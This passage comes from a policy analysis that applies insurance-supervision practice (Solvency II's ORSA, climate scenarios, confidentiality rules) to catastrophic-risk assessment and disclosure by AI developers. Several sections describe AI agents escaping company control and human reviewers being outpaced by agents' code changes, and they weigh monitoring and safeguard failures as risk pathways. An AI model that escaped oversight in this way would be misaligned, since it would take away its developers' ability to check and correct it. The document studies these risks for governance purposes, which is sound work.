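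A few insurers had managed to model climate scenarios. One assumed a high-emissions pathway and raised its estimated losses by 38% for flooding and 82% for coastal flooding. Another ran a reverse stress test in which four European windstorms struck in one year and its reinsurance ran out before the fourth. It then added a reinsurer's default and a financial crisis to the scenario.

### EIOPA's opinion and guidance

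In its 2021 opinion, EIOPA told national supervisors to expect insurers to identify their material climate risks and, where appropriate, test them against at least two long-term scenarios. An insurer that concludes climate change is not material should explain how it reached that conclusion. EIOPA accepted less precision in the long-term analysis than in the rest of the ORSA, and let insurers new to this analysis start with a largely qualitative version.

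In August 2022, EIOPA followed this with optional guidance, meant partly to reduce costs for small and medium-sized insurers. The draft version, EIOPA's *Consultation paper on Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment* (2021), works through examples using two invented insurers, one life and one non-life, both based on data from real companies. It suggests that an insurer first describe its business, then research every way climate change could affect it, and only then judge each effect by the size of the exposure, the impact and the probability. This order is useful because the company has to write a risk down before it can dismiss it.

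Some respondents feared that insurers would treat the examples as binding and copy them without thinking about their own business. In its *Feedback statement* (2022), EIOPA agreed that a diversity of approaches matters and called flexibility a key principle at this early stage. Lowet (2022), in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA*, asked why EIOPA was publishing guidance before legislators had agreed on a duty. Insurers ended up with more than five years to practise between the opinion and the law.

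### Article 45a step by step

Article 45a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the Solvency II directive, requires every insurer to assess whether it has any material exposure to climate change and to demonstrate its conclusion in its ORSA. Under Solvency II, a risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of those who use the information, which for an ORSA means the board and relevant staff. A weakness of this definition is that a board that has already made up its mind could call almost any risk immaterial.

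Existing reinsurance can also hide a material risk. With its reinsurance, the coastal insurer would stay above its 130% limit after a severe storm, so its managers might conclude that climate change is not material. But if the same kind of storm cost €70 million by 2050 instead of €45 million, and nothing else in the plan changed, own funds would fall to €107 million and the ratio to 113%. If no reinsurer would cover that coast any more, own funds would fall to €90 million against an SCR of €120 million, a ratio of 75%. In its opinion, EIOPA warns insurers not to dismiss physical risks prematurely just because they currently have reinsurance.

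An insurer with material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it goes significantly higher. The low-warming scenario has the largest transition risks because it involves a fast move away from fossil fuels. The article does not define "significantly", so one insurer could choose 2.5°C and another 4°C. Insurers also decide how the warming translates into storms, claims and share prices, although they can borrow from published scenarios such as those of the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors.

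The insurer must analyse each scenario's effect on its business at least every three years, and more often if its climate risks warrant it. It must review the scenarios themselves at least every three years, taking account of how well its earlier tools worked. Small and non-complex insurers need not produce scenarios, but they must still do the materiality test.

Larger insurers must also state in their annual public report whether they have material exposure to climate change and, where relevant, whether they have taken any action. Analysts can then compare an insurer's claim that climate change is immaterial with what it insures.

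The related technical standards on sustainability risks were not yet final in August 2026, according to Milliman's *Solvency II sustainability risk plans* (2026), but insurers have to assess materiality without them. The German insurers' association GDV describes a draft with many minimum indicators for the materiality analysis. These indicators would make it harder for insurers to dismiss a risk on little evidence, but could also turn the analysis into form-filling.

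### What changed after the opinion

EIOPA checked on progress in 2024 and reported its findings in *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025). Most insurers in the exercise now included climate scenarios in their ORSA, covering both physical and transition risks. Many had quantified the effects, and a growing number had linked the results to specific actions. Insurers still struggled with poor data and with looking further ahead than usual.

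EIOPA gives no exact shares, which makes the improvement hard to measure. The sample covered about 85% of the market but only 26% of companies, so it consisted largely of big insurers. "Most" of that 26% could be as little as 13% of all insurers, the same figure as in the earlier survey. The share almost certainly rose, but the published numbers don't establish how far the practice has spread among small companies. They also don't show how much of the increase is due to the opinion, since insurers knew that a law was coming too.

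The results on materiality are more troubling. Outcomes differed between countries whose insurers had comparable exposures, and differences in risk did not seem to explain this fully. EIOPA says this may indicate that similarly exposed insurers use different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition. If so, whether an insurer finds climate risk material depends partly on how thoroughly it assesses that risk. EIOPA wants national supervisors to follow this up.

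### Do common scenarios narrow a company's thinking?

AMICE warned that a preset requirement could cause "tunnel vision" and make insurers miss other important developments. It also argued that standard scenarios may give a false feeling of control and that they contradict the purpose of an ORSA, which is for the company to do its own analysis. EIOPA's stakeholder group, which Lowet quotes, doubted that it was wise to rely on "one or a couple of climate scenarios" when so many variables matter.

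This worry is reasonable and may apply even more to AI, where the worst danger could be one that nobody has put in a scenario. But when insurers had a free choice, at least 87% of the ORSAs in EIOPA's survey included no climate scenario. Article 45a sets only a minimum, so insurers may add more scenarios. AMICE itself accepted that common scenarios might be useful when a supervisor wants to examine the whole industry.

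AI developers could reduce the danger by having staff write the company's own scenarios and send them to the board before the authority releases that year's common ones. The board and the authority could then see what staff had thought of unprompted.

### Choices for AI developers

Developers know the technology best, but if they set the common scenarios, each would be tempted to choose assumptions under which its own safeguards work. An authority could instead set a few main assumptions with the help of outside scientists and leave each company to work out the consequences, much as Article 45a fixes the temperatures and leaves the rest to the insurer. This would be harder for AI, which has no single quantity like temperature that everyone measures in much the same way, and no internationally agreed limit like 2°C. The authority would therefore have to choose several assumptions and justify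 them.

Two common scenarios would probably be enough. Each extra one takes staff time away from the company's own scenarios, and two allow an authority to compare developers. Comparison matters because a company's plan may work only if other companies don't make the same one. If four developers all intend to call in the same outside evaluator in an emergency, each plan may look sound on its own, but the evaluator cannot help all four at once. Mack makes a similar criticism of the insurance rules, and thinks they should include regular climate stress tests of the whole financial system.

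The simplest way to stop the largest AI developers from declaring a risk immaterial would be to drop the materiality test for the common scenarios. Insurance law needs the test because it covers many companies, some with little exposure to climate change. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and all of them would run both scenarios. A materiality test would still be useful for other risks, but a developer should apply it as if its safeguards had failed, for the same reason that an insurer should not dismiss flood risk because it has reinsurance. Any exemption should depend on what a company's models can do, because a developer with few staff and little revenue could still train a dangerous model.

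AI developers would benefit from separating the near future from the distant one, as EIOPA does, though an 80-year horizon would be far too long for AI. A developer could limit its detailed projection to the twelve to eighteen months suggested earlier and add a rougher analysis covering about three years. It should update the scenarios at least once a year, since a three-year-old AI scenario would be nearly useless.

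### Two illustrative AI scenarios

The two scenarios below are invented, and an authority might choose quite different numbers. Both cover three years.

| Assumption | Steady progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside the company | Staff direct the AI agents; changes to training code double every year | Agents run most projects; changes to training code double every three months |
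| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Still distinguish new models from old ones | Stop doing so within a year |
| Spread of capabilities | Freely available models match today's best within a year | Thieves steal a leading developer's best model |
| Money | Revenue falls 30% short of plan | Customers press for faster releases |

Steady progress also has dangers, as the low-warming scenario does for insurers. A developer whose revenue falls short may want to cut its safety staff just as weaker companies acquire models that can do serious harm.

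To use the scenarios, a developer would ask when each of its main safeguards would stop working. Suppose it relies on staff to review every change its AI agents make to training code. The agents make 1,000 changes a week, and the staff can review 3,000. Under steady progress, the agents reach 3,000 changes a week after about 19 months. Under rapid progress, they reach that level in less than five months, which could be before the developer's next six-monthly report.

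Hiring would not help much in the rapid scenario, because tripling the number of reviewers would delay the shortage by less than five months. Before the shortage began, the board would have to decide whether to limit the number of changes or find another way to check them. An automated reviewer might work, but the company would first have to test whether it misses the same errors as the agents it checks.

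## Measuring catastrophic risk without a capital requirement

A developer that runs the rapid scenario learns when its reviewers will fall behind, but not whether the resulting risk is too large to accept. The coastal insurer's board could judge whether its risk was too large because every loss in its assessment affected the same ratio, which had a limit of 130%. An AI developer's board has no such ratio, so it needs another standard for judging its results.

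### What capital does in an ORSA

Capital serves three purposes for an insurer. It provides a common unit for different risks, so the coastal insurer could add storm losses to losses on hotel loans. It provides a threshold for intervention, because an insurer whose own funds fall below the SCR must show its supervisor how it will recover. It also absorbs losses, since the insurer uses its own funds to pay claims it did not expect.

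Four things might take its place at an AI developer, and none of them does all three jobs.

| Substitute | Common unit | Line with consequences | Absorbs the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the probability of a defined harm | Yes, if the estimates are sound | Only if the board or a law attaches some | No |
| Capability threshold tied to safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Margin below a dangerous capability | No | Yes, and earlier | No |
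| Compulsory insurance or other financial backing | Money only | Yes, if the law forbids operating without it | Partly |

A risk threshold for AI has to be much stricter than the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). The SCR is set at a 1 in 200 chance of failure each year, which comes to 4.9% over ten years. That may be tolerable when failure costs policyholders money and another company can take over the policies. But if five AI developers each ran the same yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 22%.

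### Limits on probability

A board could set a maximum yearly probability for a defined harm, such as an incident that crosses California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Other dangerous industries already have such limits. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

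This is the only substitute that lets a board add a biological risk to a cyber risk and compare the total with a limit. The board still needs more than one limit, because under a single limit an incident that kills 60 people would count the same as one that kills 60,000.

Nobody can check the result against a record of AI catastrophes, whereas aircraft engineers can at least test each part and compare the results with flight records.

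### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further. Staff can test for the capability without estimating how likely anyone is to misuse it, and the result determines which safeguards are required.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) describes a case from April 2026 that shows how safety thresholds work and how they fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten tries, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its framework, added safeguards and restricted some uses to trusted customers. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the stronger model did not trigger any requirements under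 it, whatever else the company chose to do.

A shared minimum would fix that problem, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has published a generally accepted set of thresholds. Anterola and colleagues propose that enhanced safeguards start once a model completes the whole simulated attack, with the computing budget and number of tries fixed in advance. Existing thresholds can also be worded too loosely to apply. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

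Capability thresholds identify a source of risk but don't measure its size, which also depends on how the model is released. The same model is far more dangerous if anyone can download it than if 50 vetted companies can use it under supervision. Separate thresholds also don't show the board the total risk, because a model that falls just short of three thresholds is treated as acceptable on all three.

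### Margins

The coastal insurer's limit of 130% left room for error above the legal minimum. A developer could similarly act while a model's measured capability is still some way below the dangerous level. This makes sense because tests miss capabilities and models improve between tests. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies tend to treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows only the least.

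Deciding how wide the margin should be is much harder, because the number of steps a model falls short by is a poor guide to the danger. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never completed the attack in ten tries. A margin of 16 steps might have looked comfortable, but two months later Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in six tries out of ten. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but completed it only twice.

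Ten tries are also too few for a precise estimate, since two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten tries about 6% of the time. Models in these tests also got further with more computing power, and the improvement had not levelled off at the largest amount tested. A developer that wants a meaningful margin should therefore test with as much computing power as a well-funded attacker would have, run many more tries, and add an allowance for how much its models will improve before the next test.

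### Insurance and other financial backing

Compulsory insurance is the only substitute for a capital requirement that would pay anyone after a disaster. The usual argument for it is that developers are "judgment-proof" against the largest losses, meaning they could not pay the full damages. Without insurance, a developer with $5 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $50 billion accident than from a $5 billion one. An insurer would charge the developer every year for the risk of larger losses and could charge less if the developer took more care.

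Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tests this argument against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Many of the startups plausibly could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI. Those judgments date from 2025, and the startups' finances change quickly. OpenAI's revenue grew to $3.7 billion in 2024, but one estimate Trout cites put its loss that year at $5 billion.

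Trout used to treat the shortfall in assets as the industry's main problem. He now thinks other distortions matter at least as much, particularly the race for market share, overconfident founders and the temptation to leave expensive safety research to competitors. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times.

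There is a strong argument against relying on a capital requirement alone for AI developers. Capital restrains insurers partly because it is scarce, so an insurer with a riskier plan must raise more of it or grow more slowly. An AI developer that expects to win one of the largest markets in history may treat a $20 billion requirement as a cost of doing business.

Trout still favours compulsory insurance, but for different reasons. His version would apply only to the few leading developers and cover only named catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more. It would exclude pure captives, because a developer insured by its own subsidiary would be paying itself. Today's policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few insurers would cover up to a few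 hundred million dollars, at annual premiums of 6–10% of the limit, but that the market would fail much beyond $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the authorities would have to make insurers pool the risk.

The main objection is that insurers cannot price a particular developer's risk. If a developer paid $30 million a year for $300 million of cover, much of the premium would probably be a charge for uncertainty, so the developer's board could not use it to estimate the size of the risk. Trout answers that insurers can still insist on precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. His case studies suggest that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they know about, including nuclear accidents, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures during the pandemic. Trout works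 for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea. This makes his finding about assets more persuasive, because it weakens a popular argument for his own trade.

Even a perfect insurance policy pays only money. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, $20 billion would run out after 2,000 deaths. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their account of risk mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

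### How researchers estimate AI risk

A probability limit is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Most methods so far multiply the number of attacks per year by their chance of success and the harm from each success, then compare the result with the same estimate for a world without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so AI adds $25 million.

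*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, divide each attack into steps, ask experts how much an AI model with a given test score would help at each step, and combine the answers in a simulation. The paper describes this as an initial attempt with limitations.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates risk where rare, enormous losses dominate, which is the case that matters here. They also acknowledge that it treats some related quantities as independent, relies on experts who may share a bias, and gives no figure for total risk. Building one model of one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

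Assuming independence can greatly change a risk estimate. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when a single skill decides all five. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that could be related, but most current models treat every pair as independent.

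Anterola and colleagues tried to go further and express cyber thresholds in dollars. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. The estimate starts from a worldwide total of $500 billion, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other inputs are their own judgments. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. They are confident only that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year.

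About 73% of the paper's figure comes from ordinary crime such as phishing. A board could not use such a total to judge how likely a single disaster is, because a thousand frauds of $1 million each add up to $1 billion without being a catastrophe. For biological weapons, the paper found too little evidence to give a number. For automated research, it replaced harm with the speed of AI progress as the measure. A board would therefore have one risk expressed in dollars, another in deaths and a third as a growth rate.

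### A limit of 10 in 100,000

In this invented example, a developer's board sets a limit of 10 in 100,000 per year on the chance that the company causes a catastrophe, the same as the upper British threshold for a nuclear plant. The staff identify three pathways to catastrophe and estimate a range and a most likely value for the probability of each.

| Pathway | Low end | Most likely | High end |
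|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use a model to build a biological weapon | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Customers use a model to attack critical infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| AI agents inside the company escape its control | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Total per 100,000 | 4 | 9 | 70 |

The low ends add up to 4, which is well within the limit. The high ends add up to 70, seven times the limit. (Adding is close enough when the chances are this small.)

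The most likely values add up to 9, so managers who want to proceed can report a narrow pass. But each range extends much further above its most likely value than below it, and an average should reflect that. A common formula, which Murray and colleagues use for some of their quantities, adds the low end, four times the most likely value and the high end, then divides by six. It gives 4.8, 4 and 9.5, a total of 18.3, so the same estimates now fail the test by a wide margin. Using the midpoint of each range would give a total of 37.

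Risk estimates also depend on who makes them. Murray and colleagues compared estimates from human experts with estimates from AI models instructed to act as experts. For a system able to solve every task in a well-known hacking test, the models gave much lower estimates of its usefulness to attackers. There is some reason for the lower estimates, since the test consists of puzzles and not real attacks. But a developer could lower its estimated risk just by changing who makes the estimates.

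The board should therefore choose the method and the estimators before anyone has seen a result, and write both into its risk policy. For a limit like this one, it should use the high end of each estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that enforcing a limit may call for cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher figures can be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first.

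All three high ends are unlikely to be right at once if the errors are unrelated. But if the testers failed to draw out what the model can really do, all three estimates are too low together. The rule would sometimes block activities that are in fact safe, because ignorance alone can push a high end above the limit. Accepting the low ends, however, would reward ignorance, because a developer could skip its tests, keep a wide range and point to the bottom of it. The stricter rule gives the developer a reason to do the tests.

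The board can also use the range to decide where to act. Suppose restricting the model to vetted customers would cut the risk from the first two pathways by 90%. Their high ends would fall to 2 and 1, but the total would still be 43 because the restriction does not affect agents inside the company. If tighter limits on what those agents can access would bring the third high end down to 6, the total would be 9 and the developer could go ahead. If the staff cannot support that figure, the board should postpone handing more work to the agents while the staff run the experiments most likely to narrow the range.

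### Whether to give numbers at all

Some experts at the workshop doubted that detailed models are worth building on such thin evidence. A model with dozens of inputs can give a false sense of accuracy when small changes in a few guesses would change the result a lot. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns that many current methods produce estimates closer to a lower bound, because they cover only the scenarios their users chose to model. A board that saw "9 in 100,000" could easily forget these limits and treat the question as settled.

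Collman and colleagues take the opposite view. Writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, they reviewed five companies' frameworks as of March 2025. None of the frameworks provided for estimating any probabilities. They argue that a company that goes ahead has already judged the risk to be low enough, and that leaving out the number only hides that judgment from people who might dispute it. They want companies to give a number even if it is a guess, and to state high uncertainty where understanding is poor. They also suspect that companies avoid estimating the risk because an honest total would look unacceptable. Several of the frameworks have changed since the review. The suspicion about motives is hard to prove, but the main argument does not depend on it.

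On balance, Collman and colleagues have the better case, provided that the developer gives a range. Describing a risk in words still involves guesswork. Someone used to everyday risks might call both 4 in 100,000 and 70 in 100,000 "low", and a board that read only that word would not know that one figure is within its limit and the other exceeds it. As Murray and colleagues point out, a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage is also harder to prove wrong than a forecast of a tenfold increase.

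Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most. Given the sceptics' warning, a board should trust that answer more than either figure. The developer should also have at least two teams make the estimates separately, since the board would learn more from seeing a large gap between them than from an average that hid it.

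Murray and colleagues hope to test their method by publishing predictions before other researchers measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. A developer's prediction log could cover similar experiments, and a team that predicted their results poorly would deserve less trust on estimates that nobody can test.

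## Confidential reports and public disclosure

A developer that estimates its yearly risk at 4 to 70 in 100,000 has to decide who may see those figures. Solvency II sets the rules on this for insurers. They report their ORSA results to the supervisor in confidence and publish a separate solvency and financial condition report once a year.

### Professional secrecy

Article 64 of the European Parliament and Council's 2009 directive imposes professional secrecy on everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, and on the auditors and experts acting for it. They may pass on confidential information only in summary or aggregate form that does not identify any insurer. EIOPA's *Confidential information*, the rulebook page on Article 315 of the delegated regulation, sets the same limit on what supervisors publish about their own work.

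Supervisors may still share information with each other, and with bodies such as central banks that need it for their own tasks, but the recipients must generally keep it secret too. If an insurer goes bankrupt or is compulsorily wound up, confidential information can be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, except where it concerns outsiders who tried to rescue the company. A manager who plays down a known danger in an ORSA might therefore have to explain this in court, but only after the insurer has failed.

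### What the public can read

Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council's 2009 directive sets out what the public report must cover:

- the insurer's business and performance
- its system of governance, and whether that system suits its risks
- its exposure to each category of risk, how concentrated and how sensitive that exposure is, and what the insurer does to reduce it
- how it values its assets and liabilities
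- its own funds, its SCR and Minimum Capital Requirement, and any capital add-on, with the supervisor's reasons in brief

If own funds fell below the minimum during the year, or significantly below the SCR, the insurer must disclose the shortfall, its cause and the remedy, even if it has since fixed the problem. The board must approve the report before publication.

With its supervisor's permission, an insurer may omit information from its public report if disclosing it would give competitors a significant undue advantage or if the insurer has a duty to others to keep it secret. The insurer must state in the report that it has left something out and why. It cannot withhold the capital figures under this rule.

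Article 51 does not require insurers to publish the results of their ORSA. The coastal insurer would publish its current solvency ratio and describe its exposure to storms. A careful reader might work out from this what a severe storm would do to the insurer today, but only the supervisor would learn that the same storm at the end of the growth plan would take the insurer below its SCR.

### The public report from 2027

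The European Parliament and Council's 2025 directive divides the public report into two parts. According to the preamble, the first is mainly for policyholders and contains the key information on the business and its performance, capital and risks. The second gives analysts more detail. For example, the effect of removing the special adjustments to long-term liabilities belongs only in the second part, because knowing it would probably not affect an average policyholder's decisions.

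Auditors will have to check at least the balance sheet. Small and non-complex insurers and captives are exempt unless their country already requires an audit. Insurers get longer deadlines to allow time for the audit. It covers the figures that are easiest to check, but readers must judge the insurer's description of its own governance for themselves.

Insurers must also publish the numerical targets in their sustainability risk plans each year. The climate exposure statement required of larger insurers makes one conclusion of the ORSA public, but the analysis behind it can be shared with the supervisor alone.

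### The arrangement for AI

Developers' frameworks and their reports on released models are public. Under California's SB 53, companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

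The confidential summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 treats these summaries as more secret than its other confidential reports. State officials may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised annual report, which covers only incidents. The office must also review the incident reports that developers send, but the law does not require it to review the summaries, so a developer could comply with SB 53 for years without anyone outside the company reading one.

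In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice send the full Model Report to the AI Office. They publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company that would rather publish nothing could argue that a summary isn't "necessary".

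### How California's public assessments became confidential

SB 53 originally took the opposite approach. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version under which developers would have published on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They would have set their own schedule, specified in days, and could have redacted the text on much the same grounds as the final law allows.

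Industry groups objected to that version, but their complaints about disclosure mostly concerned other documents. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that describing cybersecurity practices in detail was almost like a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. The Chamber of Progress feared that even explaining what a company had redacted could expose weaknesses or business strategy.

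The change came in amendments dated 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists it as the last of 13 ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", but gives no separate reason for it.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) is a transcript of the hearing. In it, a representative of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. When a member asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, cited the confidential reports and the right to redact trade secrets as protections for companies.

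The law itself gives a different reason: the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. California's constitution requires such a finding whenever a law limits public access to official records. The July bill already contained almost the same sentence about incident reports, auditors' summaries and employees' reports, and the legislature added internal-use assessments to that list when it made them confidential. The stated reason is therefore weak evidence of why the legislature made the change. Commercial concerns and a need for the governor's support probably both mattered, but the record does not show how much.

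The same amendments removed two other outside checks. Developers would no longer need independent audits from 2030, and contractors lost the bill's whistleblower protection.

### Are confidential reports franker?

The usual argument for secrecy is that people write more honestly when customers, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers will not read the report. This is plausible, since a risk officer who suspects that a filter fails one time in ten might say so in a confidential report but not in a public one.

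Nobody seems to have tested this on insurers, and outsiders cannot because they never see the ORSAs. Supervisors could do so from 2027, when they will hold both an insurer's public statement on whether its climate exposure is material and the confidential analysis behind it. They could count how often the analysis is more pessimistic than the statement and publish the total without naming any insurer.

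The limited evidence is mixed. The ORSAs in EIOPA's first climate survey were confidential, yet few of them referred to climate scenarios, so confidentiality did not ensure that insurers examined an awkward risk closely. Anthropic disclosed its filter lapse in a public report, which shows that public reports can contain embarrassing admissions. But this is one example from a company acting under a voluntary policy, and readers cannot know what the company left out.

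The industry groups quoted in the September analysis objected to disclosure on grounds of security and trade secrets, but did not argue that publication would make the assessments less honest.

The law can also encourage honesty directly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it seems to cover the confidential summaries too. But only the Attorney General can sue, and a false statement is much harder to catch when one office holds the only copy outside the company.

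### Security and panic

The security argument is stronger. A full assessment might describe which requests get past a filter or how a model could escape its monitoring, and no one should publish that. Facts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If a developer published that its staff can review 3,000 code changes a week, and later that its agents now make 5,000, an attacker would know that 2,000 changes a week go unchecked.

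But this argument applies to particular details, not to whole assessments. The trade groups cited advice from the governor's working group on AI that general information about risks can be public, while details of concrete vulnerabilities need careful handling. That distinction supports publishing part of an assessment. The July bill already let companies redact for security, so security alone does not explain why the legislature dropped publication altogether. A fair reply is that someone would have to redact every assessment correctly, under time pressure, and a mistake could not be undone.

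Confidentiality also leaves some security risk. Even after the change, the trade groups warned that without "ironclad safeguards" at Cal OES, the reports could make the public less safe.

Panic is a danger in insurance. Suppose a life insurer owes its customers €950 million and holds bonds worth €1 billion, which would fetch only €900 million in a hurried sale. The company is sound unless a rumour makes everyone cash in their policies at once. Solvency II allows for this by delaying public disclosure. An insurer that falls significantly below its SCR has two months to give its supervisor a realistic recovery plan. It must publish the size of the shortfall immediately if it fails to do so, or after six months if it submits a plan but the shortfall remains.

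This argument transfers poorly to AI, because a model does not become more dangerous when customers stop using it. A closer equivalent is the risk that disclosure speeds up a race between developers. If a developer disclosed that an unreleased model could do most of the company's research, competitors might cut their own testing to catch up. That risk would be a reason to withhold details of capabilities, but hardly a reason to hide that a safeguard had failed.

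### What secrecy can hide

METR could object to the small staff survey behind Anthropic's February conclusion because Anthropic had published the report. If the reasoning had gone only to Cal OES, staff at that emergency-management office would have had to spot the problem themselves. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reports an estimate that the office's ongoing costs under the law may be in the low millions of dollars a year. That would pay for a small team, which would also have to handle incident reports.

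The governor's working group made a broader case for openness, and the July and September versions of the bill both drew on it. The group cited the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Such secrecy harms the public most when a company's private evidence is worse than its public statements, and the gap between what a developer knows and what outsiders know is widest for internal use.

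Employees can partly make up for the lack of outside readers. However, the San Francisco Public Press reports that late negotiations with industry narrowed who qualified for SB 53's whistleblower protections and which problems they could report. The protections now cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who knows that a summary is wrong has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

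### Designs between secrecy and publication

**A public summary with fixed contents.** The most useful feature of the insurers' public report is that they can never omit the capital figures. A developer has no such figures, but a law could require it to state:

- which models the assessment covers, and whether the company uses any that are more capable than those it has released
- the overall conclusion, and whether the risk is within the board's limit
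- every breach of a limit and every failure of a main safeguard since the last report, including those already fixed
- who outside the company reviewed the assessment, what they could see and what they could not publish
- which subjects the company left out, and why

The third item copies insurers' duty to disclose a shortfall even after they have fixed it. The fourth resembles a rule in the July bill that would have required developers to publish what access they gave outside testers and any limits on what those testers could disclose. Competitors would learn much only from the first item, which a company could answer in a sentence. A company might still write a misleadingly positive summary, so the authority should compare it with the full report and be able to order a correction.

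A developer could publish a description of a serious safeguard failure once it has fixed the problem, or after three months at the latest. If the problem remains unfixed by then, the developer would disclose only that the failure exists and its general nature. The EU's largest online platforms already publish redacted risk assessments after a delay. For AI, the delay has to be short, because a report released after a year might describe models that nobody uses any more. Some attack methods also work on later models, so their details should stay confidential for longer.

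**Aggregate reports.** EIOPA publishes the distribution of capital add-ons in each country every year. This works because there are many insurers, but it would work badly with four developers. If the authority reported 12 safeguard failures in total, and three companies had disclosed one, two and one themselves, anyone could work out that the fourth had eight. An authority could still describe common weaknesses in words, for example by reporting that most developers had not tested their monitoring systems under heavy load. California could start by extending the annual report on incidents to cover internal use.

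Solvency II's secrecy rules already cover outside experts who act for a supervisor, so people other than officials can read a confidential report. If one reader has a 50% chance of noticing a serious error, three readers who tend to miss different things together have a chance of almost 88%. An AI authority could let three vetted specialists read the full assessment at its offices. It is unclear whether SB 53 would allow this, because it limits access to "personnel" who need to know.

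The authority should choose the reviewers, since a developer would be tempted to choose sympathetic ones. It should also let each reviewer publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. The developer could ask the authority to remove a dangerous detail from an opinion, but should not be able to change the verdict.

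## How authorities review the reports and act on them

Letting more people read a confidential assessment helps only if someone can make the company fix the problems those readers find. Insurance supervisors can do this, mostly through questions and letters. AI authorities have only begun to acquire similar powers, and a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 tested them early.

### From the first reading to the feedback letter

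Article 36 of the 2009 directive sets out the supervisory review process. Supervisors must check how each insurer complies with the rules on governance (including the ORSA), technical provisions, capital, investments and own funds. They must also judge the risks it faces and how well it can assess them. They set the frequency and depth of these reviews according to the insurer's size and risks. The steps below are typical but not compulsory, because the article does not prescribe how to read an ORSA and national practice varies.

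Suppose the coastal insurer sends in its ORSA report. According to the report, a €45 million storm would leave it with a solvency ratio of 139%, thanks to its new reinsurance. The insurer estimates its overall solvency needs at €151.5 million and has own funds of €160 million.

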